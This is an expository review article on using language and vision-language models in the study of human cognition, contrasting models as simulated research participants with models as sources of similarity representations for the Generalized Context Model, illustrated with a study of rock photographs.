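# Language and vision models in the study of human cognition: simulated people or sources of representations

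## Two ways of using a model to study human judgement

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Its makers usually then train it further to follow instructions. Psychologists have begun to use these models to study people in two main ways. Some ask a model the questions they would otherwise ask volunteers, and treat its answers as a simulation of what people would say. Others take something narrower from the model, such as a judgement of how alike two objects look, and use it as an input to an existing theory of the mind. Both groups may use the same model and ask it nearly the same question, but they rely on very different assumptions about it.

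In *Toward the development of a feature-space representation*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues (2017) gathered 360 photographs of rocks, twelve each of thirty kinds. Volunteers who knew nothing about classifying rocks rated the photographs for lightness, grain, shininess and other visible qualities. Granite and diorite, both coarse-grained mixtures of light and dark specks, received very similar ratings on nearly everything except colour (some granite is pink or orange). Geology textbooks also distinguish them by quartz crystals, which granite has and diorite lacks, but the volunteers did not rate quartz.

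Suppose a student has studied labelled examples of each rock and then sees a new photograph of granite. A researcher wants to know how likely the student is to mislabel it as diorite.

One option is to ask a model directly. Because the material is pictures, this requires a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text and answers in text. In the prompt, which is the text and images given to the model, the researcher describes the student, shows the labelled examples and the new photograph, and asks which name the student would choose. The researcher then uses the model's answer as the prediction.

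The other option is to ask only how similar two rocks look. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, did this for all 64,620 pairs of the photographs, each time requesting a number from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). Their prompt mentions no categories. A method called multidimensional scaling (MDS) then turns the table of ratings into a map, the psychological space, where each photograph is a point and rocks that look alike sit close together. The map goes into the Generalized Context Model (GCM), a theory on which people classify a thing by its similarity to the examples they remember. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance on the map, and in the simplest version of the theory the chance that the student says "granite" is:

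similarity to all remembered granites ÷ (similarity to all remembered granites + similarity to all remembered diorites)

If the two sums come to 6 and 4, the GCM predicts that people will answer "granite" six times in ten. The basic version that Sanders and colleagues fitted has three adjustable numbers, for how steeply similarity drops with distance, how decisively people choose, and how often they guess.

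The GCM is a cognitive model, that is, an explicit, usually mathematical, account of how people produce a judgement or choice. Each of its steps is written down, so an experiment can show any of them to be wrong. Lin (2025) points out in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* that classical cognitive models contain assumptions about how the mind is built, whereas LLMs pick up patterns of behaviour implicitly from text, through mechanisms that remain partly opaque.

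### Simulators and proxies

A model that answers in place of a volunteer is a simulated participant. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which a prompt gives a description of the person or group, then a stimulus such as a short story, then the questionnaire. Some researchers also fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. An often-discussed example is Centaur, a Llama language model fine-tuned on some ten million human choices.

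Researchers can use a model as a simulated participant without claiming much about how it works. A market researcher, for example, may want a cheap forecast and not care how the model produces it. The stronger claim is that the model is a faithful simulator, meaning that it matches people's answers, including on new items, because it works as they do in the relevant respects. Most of the dispute is about whether models match people for that reason. A model that had memorised an experiment's published results would also match people on that experiment, but it would not help predict the results of the next one.

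A representational proxy supplies only the representations (here, the similarities), and a separate cognitive theory turns them into predictions. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), a study of how people and machines extend words to new objects, uses vision models this way. It acknowledges that they are "not models of human perception" but notes that they provide an explicit and reproducible similarity space. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) use "proxy" differently in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, to mean a model whose success or failure counts as evidence about a different theory that nobody has yet built. Calling this a "theory proxy" would help avoid confusing the two senses.

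The line between simulator and proxy is not sharp. When a VLM rates two rocks for similarity, it answers a question that researchers would otherwise have put to volunteers, so for that step it is a simulated participant. Sanders and colleagues themselves write that VLMs can "closely simulate human similarity judgments". *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between prompting a model as one would prompt a person and reading similarity off its internal representations. The rock study combines elements of both, since it prompts for ratings and then treats them as geometry. The VLM is a proxy there because the GCM, not the VLM, predicts the student's choice. The researcher therefore relies on imitation for much less, but anything that goes wrong when models imitate people can still go wrong in the ratings.

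### Four levels of match

"The model matches people" can mean at least four things, and researchers often cite evidence for one as evidence for another. The table names each meaning for use in later sections. Its numbers are invented.

| Level | What has to agree | With granite and diorite |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The typical answer | Volunteers' mean similarity rating is 7, and so is the model's |
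| Spread | How much answers differ across people | Some volunteers give 4 and others 9, and the model's answers range as widely |
| Change | How answers move when the item changes | A pinker granite lowers both ratings by 2 |
| Process | The steps that produce the answer | Both compare grain and colour, and weigh them alike |

One item from Schröder and colleagues shows that a model can roughly match people on one of the first three levels but not on another. They asked people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the morality of various acts, with negative numbers for wrong ones. In one, a person cuts the beard off a local elder to shame him. People's mean rating was −2.94 and the model's was −3.9, so both condemned the act. But people disagreed with each other (standard deviation 1.8), while the model's ratings barely varied (0.04). The researchers then changed one letter, so that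 the person cut off the beard to *shave* the elder. People's mean rose to 0.48, roughly neutral, while the model's stayed at −3.82. A single item is weak evidence about models in general, and far stronger models have since replaced this one.

A model can match people's average judgement without matching their spread, since the same mean is compatible with any amount of disagreement. Being very close to the average can even be a sign that a model is *unlike* a person. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, had GPT-4o rate the same rock photographs for shininess. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the volunteers' mean, while a typical volunteer's ratings correlated at only 0.80 with the mean of the other volunteers. The model is therefore a better source for the average than one more volunteer would be, but it follows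 the average too closely to serve as an artificial volunteer. Ong (2024), in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling*, asks whether a model's output is a sample from a population of individuals or something more like a summary of the whole population, and warns that treating a summary as an individual will bias the conclusions.

Asking the model the same question many times does not recover the spread either. An LLM picks each word by a weighted random draw, so its answers vary, but there is no particular reason for that variation to resemble the differences between people. Telling models to act human may even narrow it. Across 1,310 questionnaire items, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found about 61% less variance with prompts to simulate humans than with neutral prompts. (This compares two prompts, so it does not by itself show that the narrower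 spread is the less human one.) The group behind the rock studies is working to fine-tune VLMs on the whole distribution of volunteers' ratings, according to Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*.

A model could match the average and spread of people's answers to a fixed set of questions and still fail to predict how those answers would change, because a snapshot of opinion contains no information about what would change it. This matters because experiments mostly measure change. The researcher alters one thing and sees what happens to the answers. The evidence that models can predict such changes is mixed. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models given only a persona, a text and an experimental condition reproduced several regularities in how people update their beliefs. But the models differed from one another, and the study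 concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect. It also cautions that distributions can match even when individual answers differ, and it did not test for a match at the individual level.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports more negative results. All the models it tested got participants' starting opinions wrong, and the opinion shifts they produced from those starting points differed significantly from the human ones. When the researchers supplied the real starting opinions, some models no longer showed detectable systematic bias. Errors in a model's starting opinions can therefore carry over into its simulation of how opinions change, and simulating that change accurately may depend on first collecting starting opinions from real people.

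Process is the hardest level to infer from behaviour. Two students can both add a column of figures correctly, one by carrying digits and the other by counting on their fingers, and a teacher cannot tell from their answers alone who used which method. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the neuroscientist David Marr's general point that several algorithms can often carry out the same task, even with a fixed representation. Testing whether a model still matches people when the items are changed in many ways rules out some processes, because two different processes will usually produce different answers somewhere. But researchers can only test finitely many changes, and the difference may appear only in one they did not try. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls inferring similar computation from similar behaviour the "ascription fallacy".

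Researchers mean different things when they call a simulation valid. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how studies argue for the validity of their simulations. Some check whether the model reproduces the direction of an effect, some its size, some the answers of particular individuals, and some the full distribution of responses. Many then treat success in one setting as grounds for using the model in a related one where no human data exist. Hullman and colleagues argue that even a close match in the first setting cannot rule out systematic bias in the second.

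How much of this matters depends on how the model is used. A faithful simulator has to match people at the process level, at least in the respects relevant to the question, because that would justify trusting it on new items. The rock proxy only needs similarity ratings that put the pairs in about the right order on average. Variation between volunteers' ratings is mostly a nuisance when the aim is to draw one map for everybody, so a model that fails to reproduce it may do no harm.

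### How Sanders and colleagues drew the contrast

Using a model as a component predates the rock study. Ong had already listed LLMs as possible building blocks that extract features for larger cognitive models, and Dickson and colleagues had proposed using VLMs as "perceptual modules". But Sanders and colleagues explicitly contrasted the two readings in October 2025. They reported that a map from a VLM could predict people's classifications better than a map from people's own similarity ratings, but denied that such models faithfully simulate human cognition. They preferred a "proxy" lens, in which a model can provide "representational fuel for classic cognitive theories" without being a theory of mind.

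They briefly give three reasons. Models can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt. Their answers also reflect training-distribution bias, a skew caused by what their training data over- or under-represent. Finally, a model and a person can arrange the rocks in the same way while relying on different features or computations, so similar geometry does not establish a shared mechanism.

These reasons don't apply equally to the two uses. The point about mechanism counts against treating a model as a faithful simulator but not against using it as a proxy, because a proxy doesn't have to share a mechanism with people. Training bias threatens both uses. A VLM whose training pictures of granite were mostly polished kitchen worktops could produce a distorted map as easily as a distorted guess about what a student would say. Wording is a problem for the simulator but only sometimes for the proxy.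 When Sanders and colleagues reworded their own prompt, GPT-4o used the rating scale differently, but the resulting map was almost identical because their version of MDS uses only the rank order of the similarities. A rewording could still alter the map if it changed which rocks the model rated as more alike.

A third position holds that neither use explains cognition. Shah and colleagues distinguish explanatory models from mere behavioural proxies and hold that a close fit to behaviour is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient. In a reply to the Centaur work that Schröder and colleagues summarise, Bowers and colleagues object that it remains unclear how anyone would extract a psychological theory from an LLM. This objection applies directly to a simulator, but it has to take another form against a proxy, because the GCM offers an account of how similarity turns into a choice. The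 proxy does not explain why granite and diorite look alike to people, but neither did the GCM when the similarity ratings came from volunteers.

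## The case for treating models as simulated participants

Psychologists cannot observe a mind directly, so they infer what goes on in it from what people say and do. A language model learns from an enormous record of what people have said. If that record holds enough information about how people judge and choose, a model trained on it might answer a new question much as they would. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues set out this reasoning in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) and tested it on moral judgement, which many researchers thought would be especially hard for a language model.

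Researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 464 short scenarios on a scale from very immoral to very moral. The scenarios came from five earlier papers in which people had judged them, and included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The prompt gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The researchers also ran checks to make sure the model had not merely memorised the scenarios.

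They had initially doubted that this would work, and they called the result "just one anecdote" and did not conclude that models could replace volunteers. They pointed out that moral judgements may be unusually easy to predict because so much depends on features that are explicit in a scenario: whether someone acted on purpose, whether damage followed, and whether the victim was vulnerable. The match was worse where intuitions compete. For instance, GPT-3.5, unlike people, did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team.

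Dillion and colleagues also expected models to be most accurate about Western English speakers and of little use for studying behaviour such as littering or gestures. They argued that any one model can act as only a single participant, because it approximates the average human response better than the variation in responses. They recommended using models to try out half-formed ideas, pilot questionnaires and provide an extra check after human data have been collected. They advised researchers to let a model's answers shift their beliefs only a little.

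### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) claimed that their model, Centaur, could predict and simulate what people do in "any experiment expressible in natural language". They criticized existing cognitive models for covering only one kind of task each. Prospect theory, for example, is an influential account of how people choose, but it does not cover how they learn, plan or explore.

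Training a more general model required many experiments in one format. The Psych-101 dataset provides 160 experiments as text, rewritten by hand with instructions kept as close to the originals as possible. For example, a gambling game that volunteers had played with pictures and buttons became a passage that gives the instructions and then records which option the participant chose on each trial and the outcome. Each passage covers one participant's whole session. The dataset contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people, mostly in tasks about learning and decision-making.

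Centaur is built on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. Binz and colleagues left Llama's weights (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training the model processed the full passages, but only its errors in predicting the human choices counted, not its errors on instructions or outcomes. The training took one pass through the data and about five days on a single graphics processor.

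To score the model, the researchers looked at the probability it had given to whatever the person actually chose:

score for one choice = −ln(probability given to the chosen option)

The negative log-likelihood measures how well a model predicts a participant's choices, using the probability it gave to each option she took. Lower is better. Suppose a participant plays two slot machines. She picks the left one, to which the model had given a probability of 0.8, so the score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. She then picks the right one, to which it had given 0.4, and the score is 0.92. The average is 0.57. A model that always gave each machine 0.5 would score 0.69, and one that predicted every choice with certainty would score 0. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. If the model gives 0.01 to the option she takes, it scores 4.6 on that choice.

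The table gives the average scores on four tests, each further from the training data than the one before. Scores from different rows are not comparable because the experiments gave people different numbers of options.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
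| The structure of the task | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

For the first test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with 14 cognitive and statistical models, including the GCM, a version of prospect theory and several models of learning from reward. Centaur performed better than these models in all but one experiment. Its score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the option that the person chose, against 57% for the cognitive models. The improvement is real but not dramatic, and a single model achieved it across experiments where the alternatives were specialized models.

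Part of Centaur's advantage comes from information that the cognitive models could not use as freely. Each cognitive model had one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's prompt contains everything the participant has done so far, so it can adjust to a cautious or an erratic player as the session goes on. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between sooner and later rewards, the researchers also had Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones in its prompt, and it then only matched the cognitive models. A good theory ought to capture the habits people carry from one trial to the next, so using the earlier choices is legitimate. But the result suggests that some of Centaur's lead comes from picking up those habits rather than from a better account of the choice itself.

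The other three tests used experiments outside Psych-101. The second changed the story of a game in Psych-101 from spaceships and treasure to magic carpets. The third, known as Maggie's farm, was a gambling task with three options. Psych-101 has such tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The cognitive model did badly, scoring close to the 1.10 expected from an even guess among three options. Its parameters came from the most similar experiment in the training set, a two-option task. The fourth used logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test, and the researchers had deliberately kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. They had no cognitive model to compare, because none of the training experiments was similar enough to fit one.

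Centaur also scored better than Llama on six further tasks, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although the difference on one, a long sequence of decisions, could have been due to chance. A smaller version of Centaur, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did well near its training data but generalized less reliably to new experiments. Three other versions of Llama, fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions or reasoning, predicted people no better than the original, so fine-tuning doesn't by itself improve predictions.

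Predicting someone's next choice from all their earlier ones is easier than producing a whole session, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices fed back into the prompt. In the horizon task, a game with two slot machines that tests whether players try an option to learn about it, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, with almost identical standard deviations (2.89 and 2.90). Centaur also explored uncertain options about as much as people did, which many language models do not do.

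Two more results are hard to attribute to a general ability to predict. In one study, people had to guess the moves of players in economic games. Centaur, like those people, was more accurate about human players (64%) than about artificial players with matched statistics (35%). The second result concerns response times, which Centaur was not trained to predict. People tend to take longer when they are less sure, so they should respond more slowly on trials where a model spreads its probabilities more widely. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'.

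Centaur's developers call it a "foundation model of human cognition" and describe a model that predicts behaviour across many settings as a first step towards a unified theory of the whole mind. They leave turning the model into such a theory as the next step for future research. They made a start by using Centaur to improve a small theory of how people choose between products, and they report that its internal states predict brain scans better than Llama's do. Their claim about "any experiment" is much stronger than their claim about theory, and Schröder and colleagues dispute it with counterexamples.

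### Rerunning published experiments

Centaur needed millions of human choices, but researchers can test simulated participants with less data by giving an ordinary model the materials of a published experiment and checking whether it reproduces the published result. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) did this early on with four classic studies, simulating a whole sample of participants for each. The models reproduced three of them, including Stanley Milgram's experiment on obedience, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks. The fourth relies on the errors in people's guesses averaging out, and some models, including GPT-4, made guesses that were too accurate to resemble those of a human crowd.

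Famous experiments are a poor test because a model's training text will contain many descriptions of them. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used a much larger and less famous set of 156 experiments from leading social science journals, each run with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects replicated. A main effect is the influence of one factor by itself, such as whether a polite request gets more help than a rude one. Interactions, where one factor changes the influence of another (politeness might matter only between strangers), replicated in 46% to 63% of cases. Replication rates were markedly lower for studies that touched on race, gender or ethics.

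*Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found something similar for research on the effects of media. It covered 133 published findings and used more than 19,000 simulated people, according to *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), a review of such work. The simulations reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of the interactions. Interactions also hold up poorly in replications with real people, partly because detecting them takes more data, so some of these failures may be due to flaws in the original studies rather than in the models.

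Larger models are better at reproducing experimental results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared 11 models on nine experiments about business operations. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters reproduced three of the experiments, while one with 72 billion reproduced seven. Two of the experiments were difficult even for the strongest models.

Models usually produce effects that are too large. Cui and colleagues found them to be roughly two to three times the size of human effects. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the narrow spread of simulated answers. Researchers usually standardise an effect by dividing it by the standard deviation of answers within a group. If a treatment raises people's ratings by half a point and their standard deviation is 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 =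 0.33. If the model's ratings rise by the same half point but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the effect is 1.0, which is badly misleading even though the model got the change in the average exactly right.

A narrow spread also makes tiny differences look statistically significant. Cui and colleagues found that when the original study had reported no effect, the models showed a significant one 68% to 83% of the time. They suggest that less noisy data could partly explain this. But the models reproduced real main effects at about the same rates, so a significant result from such a simulation is very weak evidence that people would show any effect. If people do show an effect, the simulation is more informative about its direction.

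### Evidence from newer models

The models in those replications are now much less capable than the best current ones, and newer models can come much closer to human effect sizes. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* used data from 522 people who had rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, some of them with a credibility label. People rated headlines that favoured their own side 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, prompted with a short description of each participant, produced a gap of 0.43, and a small Llama model produced none. The label accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in the small Llama's. This is only one experiment, however.

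Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, returned to the moral scenarios with a better test for memorisation. They had 727 Americans rate 72 of the original scenarios and 72 new ones, which they wrote by changing such things as how much harm someone caused or whether it was deliberate. Across four models, correlations with people's average ratings were 0.97 to 0.98 for the originals and 0.89 to 0.95 for the new scenarios. The best of the four overall, GPT-5, reached 0.97 on the full set. Familiarity may therefore have helped a little, but it cannot account for most of the agreement. (Schröder and colleagues had found much worse agreement with a different set of rewordings.)

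To recover the spread of human answers, the same study asked models to estimate how people's answers would vary, for example what share would pick each point on the scale. This generally worked better than asking a model for its own rating 500 times. Such estimates are useful as forecasts, but they fit poorly with the idea of a simulated participant, because the model is describing a population instead of answering as a member of it. Models did much worse when asked to answer as particular people. Given the age, sex, country, education and other details of real survey respondents, Llama 3.3 70B produced answers that correlated at only 0.28 with the respondents' own.

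Ye and colleagues released Chiron in November 2026. Like Centaur, it is a language model fine-tuned on human behaviour, but they also trained it to reproduce differences between people. They built it on a Qwen model, using questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Published experiments seldom come with each participant's answers, so the researchers took answers generated by other language models and edited as few as possible until the group's averages, spread and treatment effects matched the published figures. They then trained Chiron to produce that whole range of answers from a single prompt.

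Chiron correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 90.5% of 42 cases from experiments held out of its training. Its estimates of effect size were off by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across 25 effects from eight studies. On the same effects, three recent frontier models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, were off by between 1.25 and 3.9 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.8 large, so even the best of the three had an error bigger than a large effect. Although GPT-5.2 did well on the headlines, evidently not every strong model gets effect sizes right without special training.

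Chiron also predicted individuals' withheld answers more accurately than the frontier models did, at 50% against 39% to 42% across 29 kinds of data. Ye and colleagues did not compare it with Centaur, so it is unclear which predicts people better. Because the respondents it learned from in the experiments were partly invented, a realistic spread across the group does not show that any single simulated respondent gives a realistic combination of answers.

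Most researchers who build such tools recommend them for preparing studies, where a model only has to be right often enough to save time. Ye and colleagues suggest using Chiron to test designs before running them on people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software that turns a published study into a program that simulated participants can run, which helps researchers find gaps in a procedure or try out other questions. They say these runs do not replace human evidence for claims about people.

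### The argument from generalisation

The best support for the claim that a model faithfully simulates people comes from its success on unseen tasks. A model that only looked up results from its training text would have no answer for an experiment that was not in it. Yet training on Psych-101, which contains no studies of logical reasoning, improved predictions of how people answer logic questions. GPT-5 also agreed closely with people about scenarios that researchers had only just written. Centaur handles gambling games, moral dilemmas and logic questions with the same weights, so it seems unlikely to rely on a separate trick for each task. Psychologists judge ordinary cognitive models partly by how well they predict new data, and a defender of Centaur can fairly ask for the same standard.

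The strength of this argument depends on how new the tasks were. The magic-carpet game is a familiar task with a new story, and a three-option gamble lies between the two-option and many-option gambles of the training data. In *Centaur*, the preprint of their article, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) checked whether Llama had memorised the wording of the Psych-101 experiments and found no sign that it had. But that check would not reveal whether Llama's original training text included papers describing how people behave in these tasks. Newly written material, like the moral scenarios of 2026, avoids this problem.

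A model can also carry over something as shallow as lower confidence. People are often inconsistent and confident mistakes worsen the score sharply, so lower confidence alone may improve a model's score on almost any experiment. This may have happened with the logic questions. Law School Admission Test questions normally have five options, and an even guess among five scores 1.61. If the participants had the usual format, Centaur's 1.65 was no better than guessing, and it may have beaten Llama's 1.92 mostly by avoiding confident errors. Lower confidence cannot explain everything, since Centaur's 0.42 on Maggie's farm is far better than an even guess. But Centaur's most detailed match with people, in the horizon task, came from an experiment in its training data, and the published evidence for the new domains consists mainly of scores.

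Even deep and general knowledge of how people behave would not make a model faithful. A psychologist who has taught for thirty years can predict that most students will fall for a certain puzzle, and roughly how many, without falling for it herself. She doesn't look up the answer, and she may also be able to predict how students will respond to puzzles she has never seen. A language model might predict people's behavior in the same way, using regularities in how others have described it. Success on unseen tasks is evidence that a model isn't looking up answers, but an expert forecaster would succeed on those tasks too.

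To establish faithfulness, a defender would first have to specify the respects in which the model is supposed to work as people do, because otherwise no failure could count against the claim. The tests would then have to use new experiments in which the proposed human process and the likely shortcuts lead to different answers. For example, a model that predicts a gambler's choices well may track how she learns the value of each slot machine, or it may rely on the rule that people tend to repeat their last choice. While one machine stays best, both approaches make nearly the same predictions. If the researcher secretly makes that machine stop paying, a gambler who is learning will switch after some losses, but the rule predicts that she will keep playing it. The model would have to match people in when they switch, where they are slow, and how much they vary from one player to the next. It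 would have to keep doing so across many such changes without retraining.

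## The case for using models to supply representations to existing theories

Unlike a simulated participant, a representational proxy only has to match people in which things look alike, because a theory already tested on people accounts for the rest of their behavior. Researchers use proxies mainly because they lack similarity data. Theories of how people categorize things can't make predictions without these data, and nobody has them for most natural objects.

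### Too many pairs to rate

For decades psychologists avoided this problem by studying simple shapes. An experimenter who draws circles of different sizes, each with a line at a different angle, knows from the start that they differ in two ways. Rocks differ in many ways, some of them hard to name.

The traditional solution is to ask people how similar each pair of objects looks. But *n* objects form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Thirty rocks form 435 pairs, 360 form 64,620, and 720 would form 258,840. Nosofsky and colleagues had 274 students rate 465 pairs of rock photographs each. After the researchers dropped 21 students whose answers barely agreed with the group's, 117,645 ratings remained, an average of fewer than two for each of the 64,620 pairs, and many pairs had none. With each student rating 465 pairs, collecting 20 ratings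 for every pair would take about 2,800 students.

Researchers have tried several shortcuts. Volunteers can rate each rock for named features, which takes far fewer judgements but leaves out any feature that nobody thought of. Nosofsky and colleagues' model based on such features accounted for 77% of the variation in average similarity between types of rock, compared with 97% for an eight-dimensional map, though the map had nearly 3,000 adjustable numbers and the feature model had 21. Volunteers can also drag pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together. This is quick but tends to hide some of the ways complex objects differ.

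In *Using Deep-Learning Representations of Complex Natural Stimuli as Input to Psychological Models*, Sanders and Nosofsky (2018) trained neural networks to place rocks on the human map, which was based on people's ratings. The networks learned from 180 photographs with known positions and accounted for about 77% of the variation in the positions of 90 photographs not used in training. The researchers then had the networks place 120 new rocks, and used the Generalized Context Model (GCM) to predict how well volunteers would classify them. The predictions came very close to people's average accuracy, although there were only six averages to match. This method extends a human map to new objects, but somebody still has to collect the ratings for the original map.

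A vision-language model (VLM) can rate every pair without volunteers. To check the quality of its ratings, researchers process them the same way as human ratings.

### From ratings to a map

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) arranges points so that their distances fit the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose volunteers rate the similarity of granite and diorite as 8, diorite and obsidian (a black volcanic glass) as 3, and granite and obsidian as 2. Putting granite at 0 on a line, diorite at 1 and obsidian at 4 gives distances of 1, 3 and 4, so the most similar pair is closest together and the least similar pair is farthest apart. With three rocks, many other arrangements would fit equally well. With 360, each point has to fit its ratings against 359 others, so its position is much more constrained.

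For a large set, a program starts from a rough arrangement, measures the distances between the points and compares their order with the order of the ratings. It then moves the points to reduce the mismatch, called stress, and repeats these steps until the stress stops falling. This version of MDS is called nonmetric because it uses only rank order. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions. Adding dimensions reduces the stress but also makes it easier to fit noise. For the 360 rocks, a statistic that penalises extra dimensions favoured six, but Nosofsky and colleagues kept eight because they could interpret the additional two.

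Multidimensional scaling (MDS) can reveal structure that researchers did not specify in advance. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues describe a classic example in which MDS recovers the colour wheel from people's judgements of how similar pairs of colours are.

The axes of such a map are arbitrary at first, because rotating the whole map leaves the meaningful part, the distances between points, unchanged. A map from a model and a map from people could therefore have nearly the same layout but look unrelated because one is rotated. Procrustes analysis aligns them by shifting one map, rotating it, flipping it if necessary, and stretching or shrinking each axis to minimize the total squared distance between matching points. The researcher can then compare the maps one axis at a time and check, for example, whether the rocks at the light end of the human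 map are also at the light end of the model's.

Procrustes analysis aligns the maps as closely as possible, so some agreement is guaranteed. But it cannot create an axis that the model's map lacks, and in the rock study some axes did not match at all.

### From the map to a prediction

The GCM starts with the ordinary straight-line distance on the map between the new object and each example that the person has studied:

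distance = √[(difference on axis 1)² + (difference on axis 2)² + … + (difference on axis 8)²]

It then converts each distance into a similarity:

similarity = e^(−c × distance)

The number *c* sets how quickly similarity falls. For two categories, A and B, the model adds up the similarities to each category's examples and compares the totals:

P(A) = (total for A)^γ ÷ [(total for A)^γ + (total for B)^γ]

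The number γ (gamma) is the response-scaling parameter, which sets how decisively people favour the category with the higher total.

Suppose a new rock lies at distances 1 and 2 from the two examples of category A, and at distances 2 and 3 from the two examples of B. With *c* = 1, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.14 for A, and 0.14 and 0.05 for B, which total about 0.50 and 0.19. With γ = 1, the chance that the person answers A is 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.19), or about 0.73. With γ = 2, the model squares both totals first, and the chance rises to 0.88. The GCM also allows for guessing. If γ = 1 and people guess on one trial in ten, the predicted chance is 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71.

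These formulas can use a map from any source, so a researcher can replace the map based on human ratings with one based on a VLM's ratings, refit the three adjustable numbers and see which map predicts people better.

### The rock study in full

Sanders and colleagues had several VLMs rate pairs on a 1-to-9 scale, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and different sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3. GPT-4o's ratings clustered at the low end, so they also tried a prompt that told it to use the full range and to choose 4 or 5 when unsure. For GPT-4o, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. The other VLMs supplied only a single whole number per pair.

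For comparison, the researchers used vision models that cannot answer questions, including a version of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and ResNet-50, which learned to name the objects in photographs. These models turn each picture into a long list of numbers, and the researchers used the distance between two lists as a measure of how different the pictures were.

GPT-4o's map matched the human one closely on most axes, with correlations of 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess, 0.86 for grain size, 0.80 for organisation (neat bands as opposed to jumbled fragments), 0.78 for colourfulness and 0.73 for roughness. The correlation was 0.67 for an axis that may reflect shape and only 0.32 for hue, which runs from red to green. When the researchers gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to about 0.80. Two extra dimensions make any alignment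 easier, but the other axes improved far less. GPT-4o's ratings evidently contained information about hue that was not captured on a single axis in the eight-dimensional map.

The researchers then used data from an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort 120 photographs of igneous rocks into ten types. The data give the share of answers that went to each of the ten names for each photograph, for a total of 1,200 proportions to predict. The table shows how much of the variation in those proportions the GCM accounts for with each map. For GPT-4o, it uses the results from the longer prompt; the original prompt gave nearly the same fit (89.1% for the core GCM).

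| Source of the map | Average match across the eight axes | Match on hue | Core GCM | GCM with five added dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
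| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

With the core GCM, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's classifications better than the map from people's ratings. This is a strong result for the proxy approach because the researchers had not trained either model on the volunteers' ratings or the learners' answers. The other two VLMs produced worse maps than people did, so the result does not apply to VLMs in general.

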